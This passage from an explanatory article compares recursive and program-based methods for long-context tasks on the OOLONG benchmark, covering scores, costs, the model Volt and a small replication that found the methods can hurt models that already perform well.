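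With this method, GPT-5's score rose from 44 to 56 on OOLONG and from 0.1 to 58 on the version with pairs. When GPT-5 could run code but not call a model on individual pieces, it scored 36 on OOLONG, because classifying the entries requires understanding their meaning.

The average cost per OOLONG task rose from $0.14 to $0.43. Across the benchmarks, the median run was cheaper than giving GPT-5 the whole input, but a few very long runs accounted for much of the extra cost. The model also has to write working code. Qwen3-Coder improved from 36 to 48 on OOLONG with one level of calls, but fell to 26 when those calls could make further calls. The researchers attribute its poorer results at greater depth to frequent syntax errors.

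*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small replication, found that the method can make results worse when a model already performs well. Kimi K2's OOLONG score fell from 86.6 to 60.0. On a simple search for one phrase, DeepSeek v3.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 85% with one level of calls and to 70% with two. The time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 seconds with one level and 344 with two. Each condition had only 20 questions, so the drop to 85% is a difference of three answers and could be chance.

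DeepSeek's OOLONG score rose from 0 to 42.1, but the rise may not reflect a gain in ability. Wang notes that in an early run that scored zero, the model had found the answers but did not give them in the required format.

Volt gives the model less freedom. The model writes one instruction, and the surrounding software applies it to each entry separately, checks the format of each result and retries any that fail. The input to each call stays small however long the list is. On OOLONG, Volt scored higher than Claude Code at every length from 32,000 to 1 million tokens, leading by 12.6 points at 512,000. Opus 4.6 on its own scored below 20 at the largest lengths. But small inputs do not eliminate errors. If each classification has a 1% chance of being wrong, a count over thousands of entries will seldom be exactly right, even if it is close.

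The best method can change with input size. GPT-5 did consistently better with a recursive program only above about 16,000 tokens, and Claude Code was slightly ahead of Volt at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. A developer can measure a failure curve for each method, then give the model small inputs directly and use a program only above the size where the curves cross.
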